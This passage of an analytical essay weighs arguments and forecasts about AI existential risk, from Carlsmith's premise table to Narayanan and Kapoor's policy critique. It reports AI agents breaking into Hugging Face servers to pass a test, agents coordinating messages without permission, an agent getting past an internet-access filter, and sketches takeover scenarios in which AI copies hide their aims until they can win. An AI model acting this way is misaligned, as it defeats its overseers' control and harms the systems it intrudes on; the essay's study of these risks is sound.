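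The list can't settle this dispute because neither side said beforehand what an alien drive would look like. If a system with alien aims and one with human aims are about equally likely to blackmail someone, seeing blackmail shouldn't much change the odds of which kind of system it is.

Whether an AI's preferences are alien may not matter much for the danger. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, one participant called alien preferences a red herring, since a single superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too. Another answered that this was a different argument from the one in the book. The first participant had wanted critics to address the best version of the case for doom, not just the published one. That is reasonable in general, but it is hard to blame Barnett and his co-authors for treating the book as the main statement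 of its own argument. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Introduction* that they wrote the book to stand on its own and cover the whole core argument.

### Whether the theory can accommodate anything

Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of reinterpreting the evidence. Every day millions of people use AI systems in situations that training didn't cover, and they almost never catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model's friendly manner shows little about its aims, because developers trained it repeatedly until it was friendly. Barnett and colleagues see this reply as part of a pattern in which the two men failed to foresee language models, or how easily developers would get them to behave well, and then said their theory had allowed for both.

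Both positions are partly right. Suppose a model with alien aims would behave well in 99% of conversations, and a model with good aims in 99.9%. One pleasant conversation is then almost no evidence either way, while one alarming conversation favours alien aims by ten to one. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore consistently take bad behaviour more seriously than good behaviour. But they have to give good behaviour some weight, because if alarming conversations count in favour of the theory, their absence has to count against it. Over millions of conversations the rate of bad behaviour becomes informative, so Barnett and colleagues are right that it matters.

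S.K. defends the theory differently, arguing that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model that wanted to would gain nothing by trying. This explains the good behaviour without abandoning the theory, but it also means that good behaviour before the critical moment can't reassure anybody. The forecast would still be a claim about the world, but it would be very hard to check in time, so people should probably be wary of anyone who is nearly certain of such a claim.

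One participant in the forum discussion disputed whether MIRI deserves credit for predicting how present systems go wrong. A program described in a 1998 paper was supposed to learn to ride a simulated bicycle to a target. Its designers rewarded it for approaching the target but forgot to penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles and collected the reward repeatedly. Researchers therefore knew before MIRI existed that a learning program could exploit a badly chosen reward. Similar behaviour in current models is evidence for that well-known idea, but much weaker evidence for the more specific prediction that everyone will die.

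Others objected to the demand for experiments. One wrote that if a failure appears only in very capable systems, a logical argument is the only kind anyone can give in advance, and it is silly to reply that there is no empirical evidence. This objection holds for the argument's logic, but the premises are about neural networks, and researchers can test at least some of them on weaker networks.

The comparison with evolution is such a premise. Natural selection changes only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent adjusts every number in the network. Barnett and colleagues think gradient descent is more like human learning. A child raised where everybody condemns lending at interest will very likely grow up to condemn it, so in that case people get what they train for. A forum participant replied that developers adjust the network's numbers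 only through a scoring rule and a rule for making adjustments, both simple enough to fit into DNA. They may be able to change every number without knowing which changes to make. The reply leaves out the training data, which developers can choose and which carries far more information than the two rules. Kraus adds that, unlike gradient descent, evolution had no engineer to supervise it, pause it to check its progress or try out test cases.

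### Whether there is a sharp before and after

Engineers have usually made technology safer by releasing a version, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. Barnett and colleagues see no reason why AI should be different unless it jumps from being powerless to being able to defeat humanity. Their example of something in between is Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't wipe out humanity. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, in which the systems can sometimes resist control but people can still correct them. They add that OpenAI's models became far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 through repeated fixes, without any grand solution to alignment.

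Yudkowsky and Soares had answered in their supplement that slow growth wouldn't help. If people tried to enslave dragons, they argued, it would make little difference how quickly the dragons grew up, because once mature they would "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues object that nobody knows anything about training dragons.

*A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a better answer that doesn't require a sudden jump in capability. A system with a 10% chance of taking over might try, perhaps because it expects stronger rivals later, and its failure would warn people. But at some point a system could be at least 95% confident of succeeding. Its situation would then differ from that of every system developers had tested, even if progress had been gradual.

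This argument seems right, but it doesn't fully support the book's conclusion. It shows that if AI ever becomes powerful enough to defeat people, there will be a first time that they depend on such a system, but not that alignment will fail at that moment. Suppose developers reach the dangerous level in one leap, and their methods have a 90% chance of failing in the new conditions. If they instead arrive in small steps and repair each failure they see, only the last step is new, and suppose the chance of failure at that step is 10%. People have only one try in both cases, but the risk is nine times as high with the single leap.

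A critic commenting on *The Problem*, MIRI's shorter statement of its case, thought an AI takeover would be about a third as likely if people had about three years to work with AI systems near human level before those systems became obviously superintelligent. The critic gave no calculation, but by this estimate someone who put the probability of takeover at 90% would lower it to 30%. A forecast that depends so heavily on the speed of progress can't be justified by Yudkowsky's advice to designers that code should be harmless at any speed.

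The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 came after most of these exchanges. It looks like the middle stage that Barnett and colleagues described, since the agents could get into another company's servers but couldn't keep themselves running. It also resembles reward hacking, which Barnett and colleagues had named among the most plausible risks. But repairing systems step by step only works if somebody acts on the early signs, and OpenAI resumed its tests after noticing agents misusing one of its services.

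### Christiano and Carlsmith

Paul Christiano shows that someone can use worst cases in research and still keep them out of his forecasts. He rejects training methods by telling stories about how they could fail, and if he had turned those stories directly into a forecast, he would have predicted almost certain failure. In April 2023 he instead put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most people die because of one at 11%. These figures are old and may be wrong, and he warned readers not to take them too seriously, since he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another.

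The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained in more detail how he reached his estimate. In a report finished in 2021 and posted more widely in 2022, he split the argument for the danger into six premises and gave each one a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. His premises concern advanced AI systems that make plans and understand how to gain power over people. These systems need not be superintelligent.

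| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in very damaging ways | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
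| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith never assigns a probability of 1 to hostile aims or overwhelming power, and a reader who disagrees with him can see which estimates they dispute. Leaving out the first two rows gives his probability of catastrophe once people can build these systems and want to, which is 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%. This is his closest estimate to the conditional forecast in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, though his systems may be weaker than theirs. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%.

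His method also has a weakness. Yudkowsky has long complained that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into many stages and giving each a moderate probability. Six stages at 60% each come to about 5%, while six at 80% come to 26%, and few people can intuitively tell 60% from 80%. Cautious-sounding inputs can therefore make an estimate about AI too low, just as the cautious inputs in the previous section can make one too high.

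In his 2025 Astral Codex Ten review of the book, Scott Alexander considers a similar chain of assumptions, in which AI may surpass people slowly, spread slowly and gain power slowly, so that the danger is a century away. He answers that it is hard to assign probabilities that leave less than a 5% or 10% chance of the full nightmare in the next decade. He shows no calculation, and many experienced forecasters in a 2022 tournament gave estimates well under 1% for the rest of the century.

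A forecaster may set a minimum probability of 5% or 10% because they can't rule a catastrophe out, which would be a mild version of the faulty inference. Alexander partly raises this problem when he lists other predicted disasters, such as falling sperm counts and the collapse of insect populations, whose advocates also say that nobody can be more than 90% sure they are wrong. If ten unrelated disasters each had a 7% chance of happening over some period, the chance of at least one would be about 52%. A researcher could compare that figure with how often such warnings came true in the past.

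### Karnofsky's army of ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that the danger from AI doesn't depend on superintelligence. Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do roughly what a person working from home on a computer can do, and no more, so the essay is less open to the objection that it assumes a godlike AI.

The danger comes from the number of copies. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that whoever trained the first one could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

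He considers the objection that people could switch the computers off. The copies might recruit human allies to rent servers for them, or make it look as if a company's machines were doing their normal work. They might also behave well until they could win, much as people stay out of a revolution while it looks hopeless and join quickly when they see a chance.

The essay is unusually clear about what it assumes. Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow them, and he leaves the question of whether this will happen to other essays. He presents the resulting risk as conditional. He has replaced the assumption of extraordinary intelligence with one about coordination, which also needs evidence. The 1,200 or so agents that found a way to exchange messages in July 2026 are some evidence that copies of a model will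 cooperate without permission, although they cooperated to pass a test and some refused to join in.

Karnofsky goes one step beyond his premise, saying that anyone who accepts it should already worry about misaligned AI, before looking at how an AI might form its own goals. If people are about to create something that could end civilisation, they should respond to the question of whether it is dangerous with "Why wouldn't it be?" This is a sensible rule for assigning the burden of proof, and a designer could adopt it. It doesn't produce a probability, and Karnofsky doesn't give one in that passage.

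### Yampolskiy's near-certainty

The clearest case of the faulty inference is probably the estimate by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. In 2024 he put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a hundred years at 99.9%, based on arguments that certain things are impossible. He argues that people can't fully predict an agent smarter than themselves, because that would require being as smart as it is, and that they can't fully check a system that keeps changing. He also argues that no AI can obey every order, because an AI told to disobey will fail to follow the order whatever it does. He compares a superintelligence that stays safe forever to a perpetual motion machine.

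If all of these arguments are correct, nobody can guarantee control. That matters a great deal to a designer who wants a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often control would fail. A soldier can't obey an order to disobey either, yet most armies still keep control of their soldiers. People also can't predict every move of a strong chess program, but they can predict that it will win, so an observer may know the outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it.

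A long period helps Yampolskiy's case, because even a small risk adds up if it never goes away. If the chance of catastrophe is r in each year, the chance of at least one in a century is

1 − (1 − r)¹⁰⁰

The total reaches 99.9% only if r stays at about 6.7% a year, with no improvement as people learn. If r were one in 10,000, the total would be about 1%. The impossibility arguments are about what can't be guaranteed, so they show at most that r is above zero. Yampolskiy needs separate evidence that r is close to 6.7% rather than one in 10,000.

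### Whether anyone can estimate the probability

Recent estimates vary widely. Alexander puts MIRI's at around 95–99%, though he calls its staff cagey about it. He puts his own below 25% and describes most people in AI safety as somewhere around 5%, 15% or 30%. In the forum discussion of the Mechanize essay, a participant gave less than a 0.001% chance that any one being would come to dominate all others within ten years. He called that figure "just a guess" and said he stood by it.

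Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that all such probabilities are guesses. They see three ways for a forecaster to persuade a sceptic. One is to count similar past events, called a reference class, as a car insurer counts past accidents among drivers in the same city. They think AI has no reference class. People have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but these provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

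A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a model. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to work out how often a huge one should happen. Narayanan and Kapoor know of no comparable theory for technology and politics. Without a basis for calculation, she can only offer her judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

The main example is dated but still instructive. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament that paid participants to persuade one another, though few changed their minds. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers too close to zero to see on the graph.

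Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions doesn't solve the problem. In a hypothetical comparison, one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same except that she never goes below 1%. They answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The second forecaster exaggerates rare dangers, perhaps enormously, but this affects only one question in a hundred and lowers her score very little there. By a common scoring rule, the first forecaster would lead by about 0.0001 points a question on average. Each would have to answer roughly a hundred million questions before that lead could be distinguished from luck.

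The figure assumes that the forecasters answer different questions, so one may face more surprises by chance. If they answered the same questions, much of the luck would cancel out, and a rough calculation brings the figure down to about a hundred thousand. It falls to about a thousand if every event has a true probability below 1%. Forecasters could conceivably build up a record of that size for rare events such as coups or bridge collapses. Nobody has a thousand events much like an AI takeover, so the objection about reference classes still holds, even though the required number is smaller than it first appears.

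Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who fear AI are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also impose an unlimited penalty on someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens, which may push an unsure forecaster towards the top of her range. If so, the estimate itself includes caution, which is the problem raised in the objection to the reply.

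They are less convincing when they suggest that reporting an average inflates the risk. The average may be well above most of the values a forecaster considers possible, but it is the figure Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted scientists to report, and a forecaster who uses it isn't being cautious.

A reader of the essay raised a problem that affects high and low estimates equally. The chance that an asteroid hits the Earth can be defined as the chance if people do nothing about it. AI has no such baseline, because people are building the technology and trying to make it controllable at the same time. Two forecasters who otherwise agree may give different numbers because one assumes a serious effort at safety and the other doesn't. People who give a p(doom), their probability of such a catastrophe, usually don't say how much safety effort they assume.

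Defenders of forecasting accept much of this but still want numbers, because people who refuse to give probabilities make predictions anyway, in vaguer words. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is an estimate without a number, and another of their readers asked how they could be so confident if nobody can estimate the risk. A number at least lets two people discover that they disagree and say in advance what would change their minds. If one gives a 5% chance of a major cyberattack by AI agents in the next two years and the other gives 60%, they will learn something when the two years are up, even if they still disagree widely about extinction.

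This is a good defence of stating probabilities but a weaker defence of relying on them. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting as research, and they think a record of predicting AI's progress is a reason to trust a forecaster's next prediction about it. Such a record would help with the first premise in Carlsmith's table, whether people can build the systems, and perhaps with the second. It would help much less with the next three, which concern whether the systems would be misaligned, seek power and succeed. Yudkowsky and his critics differ most on those three.

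## What happens when worst cases set policy

A government that plans for too severe a threat imposes restrictions on people who never accepted its assumption. If it banned companies from publishing powerful AI models because one might escape control, a hospital that thought the danger absurd would lose the use of those models too. When an engineer plans for an attacker who never comes, her client has usually agreed to pay for the extra strength. If a cryptographer assumes too powerful an attacker, her encryption may run slowly, but people who dislike it can use someone else's.

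### Schneier's case against worst-case thinking

Bruce Schneier did much to popularise the security mindset, the habit of looking for ways to make a system fail and distrusting safety that rests on unproven assumptions. Yet in his May 2010 essay *Worst-Case Thinking*, he argued that worst-case thinking leads to bad decisions, bad design and bad security. He had been at a conference where a moderator asked security experts for their nightmare scenarios, and they described attacks on the power grid, communications and the financial system. Schneier answered that his own nightmare scenario was people continuing to talk about theirs.

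He used "worst-case thinking" to mean imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. He objected that people who do this look at what could go wrong if they act and ignore what they would lose by not acting. He said they also demand that anyone who proposes something prove that the worst outcome is impossible, and that they rely on imagination when they lack knowledge, so ignorance becomes a reason for alarm.

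He added that worst-case thinking can support any position or its opposite. That spring, volcanic ash from Iceland had grounded flights across Europe. Planes that flew through it might crash and kill people, but grounding them might also kill patients by delaying organs for transplant. A reader of the essay remarked that this was the same objection as the one about counting half of the costs and benefits. That seems right, since anyone who had to count the deaths on both sides couldn't use the method to reach whichever conclusion they liked.

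Schneier's two positions are mostly compatible, because looking for a way into a system is different from deciding what to do about it. Suppose a bank's security adviser uses the security mindset and discovers that a thief could enter the vault through an air duct. If she then insists that the bank stay closed until someone seals the duct, without asking how likely a burglary is or what closing would cost, she is engaging in the worst-case thinking that Schneier criticizes. Such thinking can even make a system less secure. One of his readers described companies that spend their time on theoretical flaws while ignoring weak passwords that an intruder might use.

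The burden of proof is another source of tension. Someone with a security mindset treats a design as unsafe until its designer gives a good reason to trust it, whereas Schneier thinks it unfair to make people prove that a disaster can't happen. He does say that anyone proposing a change to the status quo should have to justify it, but only by showing that it is worth its risks. This rule is hard to apply to AI because building a more powerful system and forbidding a company to build one both change the status quo.

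Some readers defended a limited kind of worst-case planning. One pointed out that the same remedy often works for unlikely disasters and likelier ones. Few buildings need a plan for lightning alone, but a fire plan also covers lightning, perhaps at almost no extra cost. Cryptographers similarly assume a strong attacker because a defence that works against her also works against weaker ones.

Another reader questioned Schneier's preference for calculating probabilities, since nobody has good estimates for events that have hardly ever happened. The reader thought invented probabilities could be worse than admitting ignorance, and blamed them for the mispriced mortgage investments behind the banking collapse. Schneier's advice to weigh likelihoods is therefore harder to follow for unfamiliar dangers, which are the subject of most of the argument about AI.

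### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, CIA director George Tenet told Vice President Dick Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists a few weeks before the September 11 attacks. Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear bomb, the government had to "treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response", and that the analysis was not the point. The journalist Ron Suskind described the briefing in his book *The One Percent Doctrine* and read the passage aloud in a PBS NewsHour interview of the same name.

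Taken literally, Cheney's statement was about how the government should act, not how likely al-Qaeda was to get a weapon, so he did not make the mistake of inferring a high probability from a worst case. But a 1% chance and a certainty justify very different responses.

Suppose an attack would do $500 billion of damage and some measure would be sure to prevent it. At a 1% chance of attack, the expected damage is $5 billion, so the measure is worth up to that much. Cheney's rule treats the attack as certain, which makes the measure worth up to $500 billion. The rule changes the decision only for measures that cost between $5 billion and $500 billion, since an ordinary calculation would approve anything that costs less. A government might reasonably pay somewhat more than the expected damage to avoid a ruinous loss, as people do when they insure a house, but hardly a hundred times more.

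The calculation also leaves out any harm the response does. A government that goes to war over a 1% chance will almost certainly cause deaths to prevent deaths that probably would not have happened. Schneier uses the invasion of Iraq as an example. A worst-case thinker could have argued for invading because Saddam Hussein might have had nuclear weapons and used them, or against invading because it might have destabilised the Middle East.

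No government could consistently follow the rule of treating a 1% chance of a threat as a certainty. If it faced 200 unrelated threats, each with a 1% chance of being real, it would have to respond to all 200 as if they were real, though on average only two would be. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), an article on Suskind's book, remarks that the Bush administration obviously did not treat every such threat as a certainty. Officials must therefore have chosen among threats on some other basis, which the rule does not specify.

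The Soufan Center's *The Value of an Analytic Imagination* (2012) describes how a policy choice can turn into a belief. If a government has decided to spend billions on fences, its analysts will eventually shape their findings to justify the fences, perhaps without noticing, or their superiors will stop listening to them. An official who began by saying "act as if this were certain" could then receive reports that it was likely. Critics of the AI literature complain about the same mistake, but here it comes from budgets and careers rather than an error in reasoning.

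The Soufan Center's example is missile defence, on which the United States had spent $35 billion although the system had failed seven of 15 tightly controlled tests. The example is doubtful because the country had been pursuing missile defence for decades before Cheney spoke. The Soufan Center also concedes that when an unlikely event would be devastating, there is a strong argument for considering every preventive measure, as long as some evidence suggests that the threat is worth acting on. If the 1% is pure conjecture, it means nothing, because the true probability could be anything from zero to 100%.

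### The swine flu figure

British officials took more care than Cheney to separate planning from prediction, but the public still confused the two. On July 16, 2009, during the H1N1 swine flu pandemic, the government published a planning figure of 65,000 deaths in the UK. By March 18, 2010, the UK had recorded 457 deaths.

The four governments of the UK asked Deirdre Hine, a doctor, to review their response to the 2009 flu pandemic. Hine (2010), in *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, explains that planning assumptions describe the kind and scale of problem that organisations should be ready for, and are not necessarily predictions. The government called the figure of 65,000 deaths a "reasonable worst case", and England's chief medical officer took great care to tell journalists that it was a figure to plan against. Some reported it responsibly, but others ran alarmist headlines, and people got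 the impression that the government was predicting 65,000 deaths.

The worst-case figure was useful for planning. In May 2009 the Home Office found gaps in regional plans for dealing with large numbers of bodies, including too little burial space and crematorium capacity. By August every region in England and Wales had a plan that could manage 65,000 deaths. Most of those deaths never happened, but that did not make the plans any worse.

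Hine blamed some of the confusion on the word "reasonable", which suggests that the outcome is fairly likely. The modellers had taken a reasonably bad value for each uncertain quantity and combined them, and such a combination is much less likely than any one of its parts. The *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* (2011) gives an idea of how this works. It tells planners to allow for up to half the population having symptoms and up to 2.5% of those people dying. In a country of 60 million, that comes to

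60,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 750,000

deaths, which is also the highest figure in the plans Britain had made before 2009. Both inputs are cautious, so unless they rise and fall together, the caution compounds, as it did in American agencies' estimates of cancer risk.

The government also published only the worst case, although anyone could see that most patients were recovering quickly. Hine thought the gap between the published figures and what people saw could have damaged public trust. After the first wave, scientists had enough data to make very accurate forecasts of the second, but officials never used those forecasts in public because they were still concentrating on planning assumptions. Hine recommended regularly publishing best estimates of the disease's spread and the number of deaths. She also advised the health departments to reconsider the phrase "reasonable worst case", but the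 2011 strategy still used it.

Her recommendation is relevant to the defence that superintelligence is only a design assumption. Officials had said plainly and repeatedly that 65,000 was not a prediction, but many people treated it as one because it was the only number available. Anyone who publishes an AI threat model without a forecast beside it should expect people to treat it as a prediction too, however careful the wording.

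The press went on judging the figure as a forecast. In July 2010, The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn* said that the warnings had "proved far too pessimistic". A worst case isn't too pessimistic merely because it didn't happen. The scientists may have set the figure too high even for a worst case, but the number of deaths alone can't show this. Some survivors might have died without antiviral drugs and vaccines. According to Straight Statistics' *Flu deaths*, one estimate put the years of life lost between those of a normal year and those of the 1968 flu pandemic, because of the ages of the people who died.

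The public sector's response cost £1.2 billion, and Williams (2010) reports that £654.75 million went on preparations such as vaccine deals and drug stocks. Hine still judged the response proportionate and effective, and she thought the preparations were good value for money because vaccination is cheap compared with the value of the lives it saves. She was more critical of commitments that the government couldn't easily reduce. One vaccine manufacturer, Baxter, had agreed to a clause that let the government end the contract early, but another, GSK, had refused.

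She also thought ministers should decide deliberately how to respond when they know little. They can provide resources for the worst case, which people tend to do in an emergency, or they can plan for the most likely outcome, watch events closely and change course if necessary. The second approach works only if warning comes early enough and a wrong decision can still be corrected. Much of the disagreement about AI policy is over whether those conditions hold.

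### More than one worst case

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that planning for a superintelligence could make other disasters more likely. They object mainly to what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can have powerful AI. Examples are export controls on computer chips, licences to build advanced models and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

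Limiting AI to a few companies looks attractive if an uncontrollable superintelligence is possible, because governments can watch a handful of companies more easily than thousands. But Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, like electricity or the internet, the main dangers will come from people using it against one another, for example through terrorism, cyberwarfare, attacks on democracy or ordinary exploitation. Concentrating AI in a few companies would give those companies more power and leave everyone else less able to defend themselves.

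Restricting access to models would also leave many products relying on the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all. In the 2000s, worms spread quickly through computers running Microsoft Windows because so many people used it. Fewer researchers would have the deep access to models that safety work requires, since only the companies' own staff would have it. If someone stole or leaked a restricted model, a society that had relied on the restriction would have few other defences ready.

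Publishing models widely spreads knowledge and defensive tools, but it could also give anyone access to an uncontrollable system. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that policymakers can simply compromise between publishing models and restricting them.

Some invented costs show what the choice depends on:

| | Superintelligence is coming | AI is a normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict powerful AI | 40 | 30 |
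| Spread it widely | 100 | 5 |

Someone using minimax would restrict AI, because the worst result would then be 40 instead of 100. Someone minimising expected loss would restrict it only if they thought superintelligence was more than about 29% likely. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the second calculation because they think nobody can supply the probability. They also dispute the 40, because they expect most restrictions to make AI risks worse in the long run. One reason is that developers who distrust users may give their own systems more autonomy and more access to data, which is how an AI would gain power. If the 40 were 110, restriction would be worse in both columns, and minimax would favour spreading AI widely.

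They also object that restrictions limit people's freedom, which they argue the state in a liberal democracy should not do on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They say that many of the scholars who opposed a 2024 California bill on AI safety did so because they thought the government was exceeding its legitimate authority and had not given convincing reasons to people who didn't share the bill's assumptions. It is fair to demand justification, but reasonable disagreement can't be enough to block regulation. Reasonable people also disagree about how dangerous many chemicals are, and governments still regulate them.

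### Resilience and the replies to it

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient, by acting before any harm occurs to limit the damage if it does. They recommend protecting institutions such as the free press, and keeping governments better informed by funding research, hiring more technical staff and requiring developers to disclose more. They also want early-warning systems, incident reporting, legal protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders, such as software developers who could use AI to find flaws in their own code. They call all of these "no regret" policies because the measures should help whatever happens with AI.

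But Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend, cautiously, some measures that could make a superintelligence harder to control, such as encouraging competition and the release of open-weight models. They ask policymakers to prefer "no regret" policies, which are at least harmless if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. These measures don't qualify, because by their own account the measures might do harm in that case. They answer that governments should be ready to change course. A government can do that by ending a subsidy, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this when they explain why nonproliferation includes bans on open-weight models.

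People who favour restrictions can reply that extinction can't be undone, whereas a government that wrongly let three companies dominate the market could break them up ten years later, though people would have suffered in the meantime. This is a good reason to count extinction as a much greater loss than an equally likely harm from which people could recover, and to tolerate some false alarms.

The permanence of extinction doesn't settle whether to restrict AI. Restriction could also lead to harm that is hard to reverse, for instance if a government used its control of AI to make itself impossible to remove. And the argument assumes that restriction lowers the chance of extinction. If it raises the chance, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear, the permanence of extinction is a reason against restriction.

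But their fear is also a prediction about an unfamiliar technology. They write that the consequences of AI policies are uncertain in direction as well as size. If so, nobody can be confident that restrictions will backfire or that they will work. A policymaker who distrusts all the estimates could ask how each policy, restrictive or not, would perform if the danger were high and if it were negligible. Incident reporting does reasonably well in both cases, while bans on open-weight models and subsidies for them each do badly in one.

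A government could also restrict only the few models that had shown dangerous abilities in tests. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that even this narrow limit would become harder to enforce each year as knowledge spreads and training costs fall. If they are right, a restriction would give only temporary protection, and its value would depend on what people did in that time.

### Lohn's alternative to a single probability

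Policymakers who ask experts about the danger from AI usually get one number. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends asking for more, because a single number does not distinguish randomness from ignorance.

Lohn's example is a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three. You know of only one star among the six faces, so the evidence supports a probability of only 1/6 for rolling a star, rather than the 1/3 you might estimate from the three faces you have seen. Lohn calls the 1/6 figure Belief. The two blank faces can't produce a star, which leaves four that might, so a star's Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from your ignorance of the three hidden faces and would disappear if you saw them.

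An expert on AI could likewise divide her confidence into certainty that there will be a catastrophe, certainty that there won't be, and ignorance, with the three parts adding up to 1. Belief is the first part, and Plausibility is 1 minus the second. To get a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance:

probability = certainty of catastrophe / (certainty of catastrophe + certainty of no catastrophe)

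An expert whose three parts are 0.25, 0.75 and 0 gives a probability of 25%, and so does one whose parts are 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. The first expert thinks she knows nearly everything relevant and is fairly confident that catastrophe won't happen, while the second has almost no evidence either way. A policymaker who heard "25%" from both might reasonably fund more research after questioning the second expert, but would gain little by funding it because of the first expert's answer.

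Lohn applies this to a study in which people worried about AI put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25% and sceptics put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. Both groups could have had the same Belief in extinction, 0.0005, if the sceptics' Belief that it wouldn't happen was 0.4995 and the worried group's was only 0.0015. They would then disagree about the strength of the evidence for safety, not the evidence for danger. Nobody asked the participants the questions that would show whether this was the case.

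He also explains several ways of combining experts' answers. One of them, Yager's rule, multiplies the experts' figures together and counts any contradiction as ignorance. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and 85% certain that there won't be one, and another is 20% and 80% certain. The rule gives:

- agreement on catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- agreement on no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
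- contradiction: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

The combined Belief is 0.03. The Plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29, or 0.32, because catastrophe remains possible where the experts contradict each other. But if the experts meant that they were 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and had no idea about the rest, their statements don't conflict, and the combined Belief rises to 0.32 and the Plausibility to 1. The same two statements can therefore support very different conclusions, depending on what the experts meant by the remaining 85% and 80%.

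The method has drawbacks, most of which Lohn admits. Different rules for combining experts' estimates can give different answers, and some give paradoxical ones. Experts have less practice at estimating Belief than probability, and they would still be putting numbers on things they can't know. The rule for turning the three parts into a probability is also questionable. The expert with 0.996 of ignorance gets a probability of 25% only because Lohn's formula leaves that ignorance out. Splitting it evenly between catastrophe and safety would give about 50%.

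Lohn expects that knowing so little about AI may produce alarmingly high Plausibility figures, and that these could lead to more aggressive policy. A catastrophe has a high Plausibility whenever little evidence rules it out, which is roughly what a designer means by calling an attack possible. The second expert's Plausibility is 0.997, while the Belief is 0.001. A newspaper that reported the Plausibility as a 99.7% chance of catastrophe would repeat the mistake made over swine flu, so anyone who publishes a Plausibility should probably publish the Belief beside it.

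### The 2026 calls to slow down

Recent calls to slow AI development rely more on observed events than the older literature on superintelligence would lead one to expect. One example is what Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote during 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in January he criticised the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 for exaggerated language that recalled religion or science fiction, but still thought the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023".

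In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments were moving far too slowly for the technology. His evidence was that four years earlier AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and that they now wrote most of the code at the biggest AI developers. He was arguing for faster policy rather than slower AI. He went further on September 12 in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. He also wrote there that AI systems across the industry were starting to contribute to their own improvement, a claim about the present that other people can check.

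OpenAI also slowed down in response to events. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it paused some of its training for two weeks. In September it announced a wider pause after an agent in training got past a filter restricting its internet access. OpenAI decided from these incidents that its existing controls had failed, without needing to assume a superintelligence.

Worst cases still matter to these decisions. In August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level, and it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. It was acting on a possibility, much as the one percent doctrine recommends, though pausing some of its own work is a far smaller response than going to war. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed their treaty before the incidents of 2026, based mainly on their forecast of what a superintelligence would do.

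Even the calls based on events need a forecast to justify what they ask governments to do. The break-in shows that some agents will attack real systems to pass a test, and that OpenAI failed to stop them. That is a good reason for OpenAI to repair its controls before running such tests again. The case for slowing the whole industry also depends on two further claims, that abilities will grow faster than controls improve and that developers would use the extra time well. Both can be checked as the evidence comes in. The case for slowing down will weaken if serious incidents become rarer while models become more capable, and strengthen if they become more frequent despite better controls.
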